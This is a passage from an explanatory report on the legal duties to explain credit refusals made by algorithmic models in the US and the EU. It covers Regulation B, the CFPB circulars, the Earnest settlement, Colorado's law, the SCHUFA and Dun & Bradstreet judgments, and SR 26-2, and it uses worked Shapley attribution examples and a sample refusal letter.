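Many refusal letters also list factors that a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), requires lenders to disclose. A lender that relies on a credit report and score must disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. The lender lists them in order of their effect on the score. Unlike the ECOA duty, which covers only creditors, the FCRA duty covers anyone who takes adverse action based on such a report, including employers, landlords and insurers.

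The key factors explain the score, which is often only one input to the lender's own model. Suppose a bank refuses someone mainly because their debts are high relative to their income. The key factors might be a short credit history and several recent enquiries, because those lowered the score most. They would accurately explain the score but not the refusal. The official interpretations therefore state that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA.

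### Two circulars on complex models

In the 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. Lenders therefore could not use an algorithm that prevented them from giving such reasons, and could not use their failure to understand their own model as a defence.

In an endnote, the CFPB wrote that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". It did not specify a test or a required level of accuracy. No test can prove that a tool has found the most important inputs, so the endnote would have ruled out many opaque models if read strictly. It could also be read more loosely as asking for the kind of testing that a careful lender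 would do anyway.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed how specific a lender's stated reasons must be. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, the CFPB argued, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of future income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or its location. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit for using businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

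Lawyers for lenders thought this went too far. Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) objects that none of the reasons on the official sample forms is as specific as the location of a business. The objection has some merit, because a lender could reasonably take the forms as a guide to the expected level of detail. But the forms list common reasons from traditional lending, and Regulation B describes them as illustrative. The regulation also says that a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", because the form's "insufficient credit references" is too broad.

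### What is still in force

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said it wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It criticized earlier guidance for often going beyond the statutes, but did not cite either circular as an example. It also said the withdrawals were not necessarily final. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in April 2026, still listed both circulars as withdrawn.

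The withdrawal did not remove any legal duty, because the circulars only stated how the CFPB read the law. The statute, Regulation B and the official interpretations together require reasons to be specific and accurate, and forbid ticking the closest item. They contain no direct equivalent of the endnote about validating approximations. A lender that relies on an attribution is still responsible if the reasons are wrong, but no federal rule on notices explicitly requires it to check the attribution method first.

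Enforcement has changed more than the law. The CFPB announced in the same notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require, but state attorneys general and other federal agencies can still bring cases.

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), changes sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15, but not section 1002.9. A revised comment refers to section 1002.9 because lenders must still notify people they turn away from special credit programmes. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, also lists adverse action notices and record keeping among the parts that survived.

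The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and a lawsuit to overturn it is pending. Its main change is that Regulation B no longer treats a neutral practice as discrimination merely because it harms one group more than another. Lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. Applicants seldom see a lender's criteria, so a notice that lists an odd one may be their first sign of such a stand-in.

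### Choosing the principal reasons

The official interpretations describe two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a scoring system. In both, the lender names the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for a group. The group can be all applicants, or only those whose total was at or slightly above the passing mark. Any other method is acceptable if it produces results substantially similar to either one.

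For an additive scorecard, this shortfall is exactly the Shapley value. Suppose the scorecard adds up risk points, so that a higher total is worse:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

On this scale, falling short means having more points than average, so the shortfall on factor i is fᵢ(xᵢ) − mean fᵢ, where the mean is over the comparison group. Take the same group as the reference when computing v(S), the average output with only the inputs in S set to the applicant's values. Since the scorecard only adds,

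v(S) = c + sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) for j in S + sum of mean fⱼ for j outside S

Adding input i to the set replaces mean fᵢ with fᵢ(xᵢ) and changes nothing else:

v(S with i) − v(S) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − mean fᵢ

The right-hand side does not depend on S, so input i contributes the same amount in every order. Its Shapley value, the average of that contribution over all orders, is therefore fᵢ(xᵢ) − mean fᵢ. The proof holds even if the inputs are correlated, provided the lender uses marginal Shapley values.

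The choice of comparison group can still change the letter. Suppose the example bank replaced its network with the best-fitting additive sum from earlier, 1.5 + 9D + 11L + 2H. The applicant with all three marks scores 23.5, and the cut-off is still 15. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the shortfalls are:

| Comparison group | High debts | Late payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
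| All applicants | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Approved applicants who scored 12 or more | 6 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Approved applicants who scored 14 or more | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The late payment ranks above high debts only in the top row. It is missing from the bottom row because everyone in that comparison group also has a late payment. Yet without it the applicant would have scored 12.5, and the bank would have lent. A lender could therefore follow an approved method and still leave out a factor that changed the decision, although the interpretations also forbid it to omit a principal reason. They don't specify which rule prevails, or how far above the passing mark a score can be and still count as "slightly above". A lender can avoid the problem by using a broad comparison group and checking how removing each factor affects the result.

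The rules limit the lender's choice of reference. An attribution that compared the refused applicant with one hand-picked customer would be faithful to the model but match neither approved method.

### When factors interact

The interpretations assume that each factor has its own points. In the example network, the effect of a late payment depends on the applicant's debts, so "the score for late payments" has no single meaning. The refused applicant's 26% is 13.5 percentage points above the average for all applicants, and a lender could divide that difference among the factors in several ways.

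| Method, compared with all applicants | High debts | Late payment | Short history | Debts and late payment together | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the combination as its own factor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Give a random applicant one of the refused applicant's values | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1 | – | 11 |
| Shapley values | 5.75 | 6.75 | 1 | – | 13.5 |
| Give the refused applicant one of a random applicant's values | 7 | 8 | 1 | – | 16 |

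All of these methods give fᵢ(xᵢ) − mean fᵢ when the model is additive. Shapley values and the other methods are therefore all natural extensions of the official approach, and a lender cannot use the "substantially similar" test to choose between them.

The choice of method hardly matters in this small example, because the late payment always ranks just above high debts, but it would matter with more inputs. Suppose the bank also scored recent applications for credit, and these put the applicant 5 points above average. That factor would rank above both high debts and the late payment if the bank counted the combination separately, between them under the second method, and below both under Shapley values. In a model with hundreds of inputs, such differences can decide which factors appear in a list of four.

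Conditional Shapley values can give credit to an input that the network ignores, as with age in the earlier example. A letter based on them could name a factor that the system never scored, which the interpretations forbid. A letter that named age would also suggest that the lender had used it, which ECOA allows only within limits. Marginal values give no credit to ignored inputs, so they suit these letters better.

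### From scores to a letter

To turn an attribution into reasons for refusal, a lender must first discard the factors that counted in the applicant's favour. Some set-ups in the FinRegLab tests left out this step.

The next step is to group inputs that measure the same thing. Suppose a model has separate inputs for late payments in the past six, twelve and twenty-four months, each of which puts an applicant 2 points above average, while high debts add 5. High debts rank first when the inputs are listed separately, but late payments rank first when grouped, with a total of 6 points, which better reflects why the model refused the application. Because Shapley values are additive, a lender can sum them within a group. It should also check the individual values, since a positive and a negative one can cancel out.

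Groups can also be too broad. If the example bank combined the late payment with the short history under "credit history", that group would rank first, with 7.75 points, but the applicant could not tell that a single late payment accounted for nearly all of it. The bank should define the groups before it sees any results, so that nobody can choose them to hide an awkward reason.

Staff can then write one sentence for each group in advance. For the refused applicant, the main part of the letter might read:

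> We have declined your application for a personal loan of $8,000. The principal reasons were:
>
> 1. A late payment in the past 12 months
> 2. Debts above 40% of your income
>
> We would have approved the loan if either of these had not applied.

The closing sentence is a counterfactual that the law does not require. It is true of the example network, but a bank should add such a sentence only after running its model on both altered applications. The bank should also make clear that the sentence describes this decision and does not promise a future one. The short history is left out because the bank would have refused the applicant anyway. A program that always lists four reasons would include it, and the applicant might waste time worrying about it.

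The full letter also needs a notice of the applicant's rights under ECOA and, if the bank used a credit report, the FCRA disclosures. Sample form C-1, in the copy of Regulation B on CustomsMobile, lists the principal reasons separately from the credit score's key factors, which makes an applicant less likely to confuse the two.

The bank should keep enough records to produce the same reasons again. These include the application, the letter, the model version, the comparison group, the attribution settings, the scores and the table that links inputs to sentences. Without a record of the comparison group, nobody could later tell whether "late payment" was listed first because of the applicant's file or because the bank had changed the group.

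### The Earnest settlement

On 10 July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, Massachusetts settled a case over notices with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the terms and allegations. Earnest employees who refused an application by hand had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models scored educational facts such as the type of degree, the rank of the applicant's school and the average default rate of its former students. Several versions of the menu did not list all of these facts, and employees picked another reason when the real one was missing. Earnest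 also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When this model produced none, as sometimes happened, an employee had to work out why the application had failed without being able to see why the lending model had refused it.

The menu problem can arise even with an interpretable model. Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen, so someone could have read the true reasons from it. An interpretable model makes accurate reasons easier to find, but the lender still needs a system that can put them in the letter. A simple precaution would be to check, whenever a model changes, that the letter system has a sentence for every input.

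Under the settlement, Earnest must adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions, and must be able to validate each reason on every notice. It must also keep records of automated lending decisions for four years, including the inputs, the model's prediction and how Earnest used it. These terms go further than Regulation B, which does not require interpretable models, and they bind only Earnest. The settlement does not define "interpretable", so it is unclear whether an additive model with hundreds of curves would qualify.

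The state based its allegations about notices on ECOA and Regulation B, which it enforced through its own consumer protection law. Other lenders can therefore still face action, despite the withdrawal of the circulars, from a state that reads the federal rules similarly. The settlement also covered alleged discrimination, including the use of schools' default rates, which the state said had penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

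### Colorado's additional rights

From 1 January 2027, a new Colorado law, Senate Bill 26-189, will require lenders to give applicants more than a list of reasons. It replaces a broader AI act from 2024 that never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the new law covers technology that companies use to "make, guide, or assist" important decisions about people, including loan decisions.

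Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* lists what a company must provide when such technology materially influences a decision that goes against someone:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the part the technology played;
- a simple way to request more information about the technology and the data it used;
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct inaccurate data and to ask for meaningful human review.

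Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them. This fills a gap in the federal notice. Under Regulation B, an applicant is told about a wrongly recorded late payment if it was a principal reason for the refusal. An error in an input that ranked tenth will not appear in the notice, even though it may have been enough to get a borderline application refused. Applicants who can see the data can find such an error. But the data will not show how the model combined the inputs, so the federal reasons remain useful in Colorado.

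Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes a rule under which a score or recommendation is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the company reviews it before or while deciding. Staney writes about hiring, but the quoted wording seems to apply equally to a loan officer who looks at a credit model's estimate. A bank could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the officer had the time, information and authority to disagree. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules also cover those two activities and set out when a company may decline a request for human review.

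Businesses objected to an October draft of the rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the compliance date. The attorney general's staff had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement does not bind the office later. Until 2030, the law itself requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to correct an alleged violation before taking action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

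## Giving reasons to a refused applicant in the European Union

In the European Union, a refused applicant's right to reasons comes mainly from data protection law, which applies equally to refused loans and refused phone contracts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, mentions a right to "an explanation" only in its preamble, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether people had such a right. The EU's highest court has since ruled that they do. That case and another, both about credit scores, largely established what the regulation's general wording means in practice.

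### What the regulation provides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" with legal or similarly serious effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. A lender may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

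Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets applicants ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to give similar information when they obtain someone's data. But applicants will often get an explanation of their own refusal only if they ask for it.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. The draft would let a lender rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Applicants would keep their right to information about the logic behind the decision.

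### When a score counts as the decision

Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, which makes it unclear who has taken the automated decision. In one case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the agency told her the score and gave a general explanation of its methods. It would not disclose which facts it had used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that its clients, the lenders, made the decisions.

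In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it would not know how the agency had calculated it.

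The ruling also means that such scoring is unlawful unless an Article 22 exception applies, even if nobody complains. The German court doubted whether German law authorised the scoring, because the national provision regulates how scores are used rather than how they are calculated. The EU court left that question to the German court.

Later cases have followed the same approach. IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that the Bremen Regional Court awarded €1,000 to a man whose score had kept him from renting a house or getting insurance. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority found that the agency KSV1870 had broken the law by automating decisions about an energy supplier's customers, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The authority ordered both companies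 to disclose more.

The court set no threshold for "draws strongly". Article 22 probably still applies if a loan officer signs every refusal that the score suggests, but it may not apply if the officer regularly lends to people with poor scores. Many banks will fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Why a formula is not enough

A customer in Vienna, called CK in the court papers, wanted a mobile phone contract at €10 a month. The operator refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor credit risk. But the information the agency gave her showed a very good credit standing and stated only that certain socio-demographic facts about her had received "equal weighting".

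An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was inadequate, but the judgment did not settle what the agency had to hand over. A Vienna court that later had to enforce it appointed an expert, who listed the minimum:

- the personal data used for each factor;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received on each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

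A bank using a scorecard, such as the additive sum described earlier, could easily complete this list because each factor has fixed points. The ranges would also be useful, because someone whose debts were 41% of income would learn that 39% would have counted as low. But the example bank's network has no single value for a late payment. With a large network, completing the expert's third item would require an attribution method and a choice of reference.

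The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), did not adopt the list. It held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court reasoned that the right exists to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. A company therefore cannot avoid the duty by saying that its calculations are complicated.

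Under the judgment, the Vienna court "could, inter alia," find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This wording allows a counterfactual explanation but does not require one or guarantee that it will always be enough. Because CK's good reported score contradicted the refusal, the agency also had to explain how it had reached the result that the phone operator received.

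### Who sees the trade secrets

Companies had often answered requests like CK's by claiming that their methods were secret. Austrian law supported them, since it generally excluded access to information that would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an answer would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the applicant may see.

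This partly addresses the Vienna court's worry that a company could give a false explanation undetected. CK had no right to demand other customers' scores, but an authority could compare them with what the agency had told her. The authority could also follow Bordt and colleagues' advice to test the model's decisions directly, if it had the staff and asked for a working copy of the model. The judgment requires companies to hand over the information they want to protect, but does not mention running the model.

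Górski reports that national courts had generally let companies withhold source code and exact parameters while disclosing the categories of data, the main factors and the purpose of the model. This division may well remain for many models, because an applicant rarely needs the parameters. However, a company can no longer make the final decision about what to withhold.

### Refusals that led to fines

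In May 2023, before the Court of Justice ruled on either case, the Berlin data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 for failing to explain a refusal (Enforcement Tracker, *Deutsche Kreditbank*). The bank's system had rejected a customer's credit card application despite the customer's good credit history and high income. The bank then refused to give comprehensible information about the reasons, according to *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* on the city's website.

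The authority based the fine on the duty to process data transparently, on Article 15(1)(h) and on the right to contest a decision. Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, said companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner", as IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making* reports.

In a similar case two years later, Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a fine of €492,000 against an unnamed financial company in HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company had used algorithms to reject several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit standing, and it did not answer adequately when they asked why. It accepted the fine, which the commissioner had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its procedures.

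In both cases the applicants looked creditworthy, so the refusals prompted questions. People with weak applications may get equally poor answers and never complain. Neither authority's public account describes a company that gave a serious but imperfect technical explanation, so the fines give little guidance on how accurate an attribution has to be.

Austria's data protection authority gave more detailed advice in a letter to the country's financial services trade association two weeks after the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It said that a general description of scoring methods would probably not be enough and that an answer must deal specifically with the individual's case. It also warned that it could fine companies that failed to answer properly.

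### Testing explanations against the judgment

An explanation must be faithful to the model because it has to describe what was "actually applied", but it must also leave things out to be "concise" and "intelligible". The court did not say how much a company may omit. The example bank could answer its refused applicant in several ways, each with a different weakness.

| Answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|
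| The network's formula | Most applicants could not follow it |
| "We consider debts, late payments and credit history" | It does not explain this refusal |
| Late payment 11 points, high debts 9, short history 2 | It does not show what caused the refusal |
| "Without the late payment, we would have lent" | It mentions only one of the facts used |
| "We refuse anyone with both high debts and a late payment" | It omits the short history, which the network also used |

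The attribution in the third row could also mislead the refused applicant. With some reference applicants, it gives the late payment 0 points, which might suggest that the bank ignored it. The court wants people to understand which of their data the company used, so this answer would probably fail even though the calculation is correct. Conditional Shapley values may instead give points to data the bank did not use.

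A counterfactual is closest to what the court suggested, and a bank can check it by running the model again, but it tells the applicant little about the procedure. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual gives no information about a model's other outputs if the model could be any differentiable function, but does if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. So an applicant told that a debt ratio of 30% would have secured the loan cannot assume that 25% would have too, unless the bank adds that a lower debt ratio never counts against anyone.

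The rule in the last row resembles an anchor, which is a set of conditions that the applicant meets, together with its precision, the share of people meeting those conditions who get the same result. In the example, "high debts and a late payment" has a precision of 100%, while "high debts" has only 50% if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. An anchor is closer than an attribution to a principle that the bank applied. With hundreds of inputs, though, a perfect rule may be too long to read, and a short one will have exceptions that the applicant doesn't know about.

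Combining these answers works better than any one of them. The example bank might write:

> We used three facts about you: your debts, a late payment in the past year and the length of your credit history. From these we estimated a 26% chance that you would not repay, and we refuse applications above 15%. We refuse everyone who has both debts above 40% of income and a recent late payment. If either of these had not applied to you, we would have lent to you. Your short credit history raised the estimate slightly but did not affect the decision.

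Every sentence in the letter is true of the network, and the applicant can contest the refusal by showing, for example, that the payment arrived on time. The bank can write this letter because its network is small enough to check completely. With a large network, the bank could still list the data and test the counterfactual, but it would have to approximate the rule and measure how often the approximation was wrong.

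An interpretable model makes a refusal easier to explain, but showing the applicant the model is not enough. Górski points out that even a logistic regression takes some expertise to follow, and a printout of 87 weights would be a complex formula of the kind the court found inadequate. Interpretable models help because staff who simplify one for an applicant can check their summary against the real calculation. The judgment does not require such models, but a lender with an opaque one must find another way to make its explanation accurate.

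It is less certain whether any of this lets people contest a refusal successfully. Günther and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Freiesleben and others, which found that after-the-fact explanations are not enough. This is probably because knowing which fact changed a decision helps if the fact is wrong, but does not show whether the lender was entitled to give a correct fact so much weight.

### Newer rights for borrowers

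The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to an explanation in more cases than Article 22 of the GDPR does. Górski explains that the right applies if the lender used any automated processing of personal data to assess someone's creditworthiness. A bank whose loan officers exercise real judgment may therefore fall outside Article 22 and still owe an explanation under the directive. The EU's AI Act, which classes credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, contains a third right.

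| Law | When the right arises | What the applicant can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Meaningful information about the logic, its significance and its consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
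| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with serious adverse effects that relies on a high-risk system | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The directive's key terms are close to the GDPR's, so Górski expects the GDPR case law to guide their interpretation. Borrowers can also put their own view to the lender. Article 18(3) allows the lender to consider only relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. An explanation that lists the inputs could show that a lender has broken this rule, for instance by scoring applicants on their social network contacts.

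Article 86 of the AI Act grants a right to an explanation only to the extent that EU law does not already provide one elsewhere. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the directive already covers it. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans. But the directive excludes mortgages, and Article 22 of the GDPR might not cover a mortgage refusal that a model and a loan officer decide together. One could argue from the words "only to the extent" that Article 86 fills this gap.

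Article 13 of the act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them, rather than applicants, to interpret the output. A bank that buys a scoring model could use this requirement to get information it needs to answer applicants. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have since postponed them. The Commission's proposal had set December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as credit scoring. Refused borrowers can already use the GDPR or the directive.

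### Explanation or justification

Before the 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, judges disagreed about whether an explanation had to cover the individual case. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the overall weight the system gave each factor, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. The court adviser in the *SCHUFA* case wanted both the overall weights and the reasons for the particular result. Overall weights, like any global ranking, may not match the reason for one refusal. The 2025 judgment makes the Amsterdam view hard to maintain because it refers to an explanation of the result as well as of the mechanism.

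Górski thinks this debate focuses too much on algorithms. When researchers showed lawyers the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret it. Górski therefore wants lenders to give a justification, meaning an account of the facts and the relevant legal and contractual rules, joined by an argument that the applicant can answer. Judges must give reasons for their judgments even when they rely on an expert, though they aren't expected to describe what happened in their brains. Górski argues that a bank relying on a credit score should also have to give reasons.

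The comparison with judges has limits. An appeal court can examine a judge's stated reasons on their merits, whatever first led the judge to the conclusion. A refused applicant has no comparable hearing unless they complain, and needs to know what the model did. The loan officer in the earlier example blamed the short credit history. That justification could be sensible and perhaps lawful, but it would fail the requirement to explain what the bank actually applied.

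Górski does not propose to drop technical explanations altogether, however. If a model refused someone partly for having no telephone, a faithful explanation would report that fact. A justification would also require the bank to argue that owning a telephone is relevant to repayment, which it might find difficult. EU data protection authorities' guidelines already go some way towards this by asking companies to tell people why each category of data is relevant. German law similarly permits lenders to use a score only if a recognised statistical method shows that the data behind it are relevant.

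Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, and that a layer of logical rules could keep the justifications consistent with how the scoring system works. Without such a check, a bank could produce a persuasive argument for any refusal, including one caused by a mistake in the applicant's file.

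## What US bank examiners ask about a model

A bank examiner, who inspects banks for a supervisor, asks whether the bank has its models under control, while a refused applicant asks about one decision. Three federal agencies employ examiners in the United States: the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the guidance on models that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had issued in 2011. The new guidance is less demanding and includes explanations of a model as one possible check among several.

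### How a bank manages the risk that a model is wrong

Banks call this work model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which all three agencies issued jointly, defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models. Complexity, poor data and many assumptions increase it. The scrutiny a model needs also depends on its materiality, meaning how much business it affects and what the bank uses it for. If the example bank's three-input network decided every personal loan, it could need more scrutiny than a huge network that sorts incoming mail.

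The bank keeps an inventory of its models, with enough information about each to understand the risks. It also considers the models together. For example, if a bank uses the same credit score to approve loans, set credit limits and forecast losses, a fault in the score would affect all three.

Developers begin with a statement of what the model is for. They test it on cases left out of the training data and on cases from a later period, and compare it with alternative methods. Validators then check three things, normally before anyone uses the model:

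- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the design, data and assumptions make sense.
- **Outcomes analysis:** whether the model's estimates match what later happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the standing to get the model changed. At the example bank, a validator might ask why high debts and a late payment together add 10 extra points. The challenge is effective only if the validator can make the developers answer and, if the answer is poor, make them change the network.

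Outcomes analysis cannot check a lending model's estimates for refused applicants, because a bank sees repayments only from people it lent to. The example network's hidden unit switches on only for applicants with both high debts and a late payment, and the bank refuses all of them. Removing the unit would leave the sum 4 + 4D + 6L + 2H, which gives every approved applicant the same estimate as before. The bank therefore cannot tell from repayment records whether the unit is right.

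This matters most to applicants who have both marks but a long credit history. The network predicts a 24% risk of default for them, while the sum without the hidden unit predicts 14%, just below the cut-off. To find out which is right, the bank needs records of loans it made to such applicants before it used the network, or it must lend to some of them as an experiment. Among 50 such loans, the network predicts 12 defaults and the sum predicts 7, a difference too small to show reliably which is right. Among 200, the predictions are 48 and 28, far enough apart that the number of defaults would rarely point to the wrong one by chance.

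### What changed in April 2026

The 2011 guidance (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve) introduced effective challenge and the three parts of validation. The 2026 text, SR 26-2, keeps them but loosens much of the rest. SR 11-7 told banks to review each model at least once a year, but the timing now depends on the model and its use. SR 11-7 also said that people who neither built nor used a model should generally validate it. The agencies now say the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its staff, although effective challenge still requires "sufficient independence".

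The consultancy Protiviti (2026) describes the change as part of a broader shift towards principles that each bank applies in proportion to its risks. The OCC had started earlier with community banks. Its bulletin accompanying the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), cites a 2025 clarification that the old guidance did not require these banks to validate models annually.

The same bulletin withdrew two documents that bear more directly on credit models: a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring and the model risk booklet in the OCC's handbook for examiners. The booklet's 2021 edition covered AI and contained the OCC's definition of "explainability", based on what bank personnel can reasonably understand. SR 26-2 has no equivalent definition. It calls for a clear understanding of a model's limitations, which a bank could have even if nobody could follow the model's calculations.

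The new guidance deals with opaque models mainly in one sentence about conceptual soundness. The agencies write that examining the theory behind a model may be important for some models, but that for others it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". This is sensible because validators can assess whether a logistic regression should add up its inputs on the log-odds scale, but a network with thousands of weights has no comparable theory of borrowers for them to assess.

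However, the agencies do not say what an "interpretability measure" is. A bank could reasonably take it to mean an attribution, a global ranking of inputs or a count of a model's rules. The agencies also do not ask the bank in this sentence to test the measure, although they call for critical analysis of modelling choices in general. Because they offer these checks as examples, a bank could benchmark its network without explaining it.

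Validators can still learn a good deal about how a model works by benchmarking it. Suppose the example bank's validators compared the network with the best-fitting additive sum from earlier. The pattern of the sum's overestimates and underestimates would lead them to the interaction between debts and late payments. Comparing approvals alone would not, because the two models make the same decisions. A bank that used an accurate additive model as its benchmark would also produce the evidence that Rudin's milder policy would require, but the agencies leave the choice of benchmark to the bank.

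### Which models and banks the guidance covers

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business that is unusual for a community bank.

The guidance defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. A scorecard whose points were chosen by staff judgment might therefore not count as a model, even if using it led to more refusals than using any neural network. The guidance would then give nobody a reason to check the scorecard, even though its readability would make checking easier.

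The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. It covers other AI models, such as an ordinary neural network that estimates the chance of default from a loan application. LEXMA, the language model that approves or denies mortgages and writes its reasons, appears to be excluded. The agencies still expect a bank to decide on suitable controls for whatever the guidance omits. As of April, they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

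The exclusion is awkward because the omitted systems are among the hardest to explain. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC's spring risk report found that banks used AI mainly for productivity and customer service, but that they might expand generative and agentic AI into "material financial decisions". It also listed "lack of explainability" and validation difficulties among the problems of more advanced AI.

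### What an examiner can do about a poor answer

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. In a footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot object merely because a bank has no explanation of its network. The examiner would have to show that the lack of an explanation had led to a more serious problem, such as false reasons in refusal letters or a serious threat to the bank's finances.

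In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC also finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit their reviews of past conduct (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* adds that the agencies want examiners to focus less on process and documentation. Examiners therefore have less reason to pursue an incomplete validation file if the model hasn't lost money.

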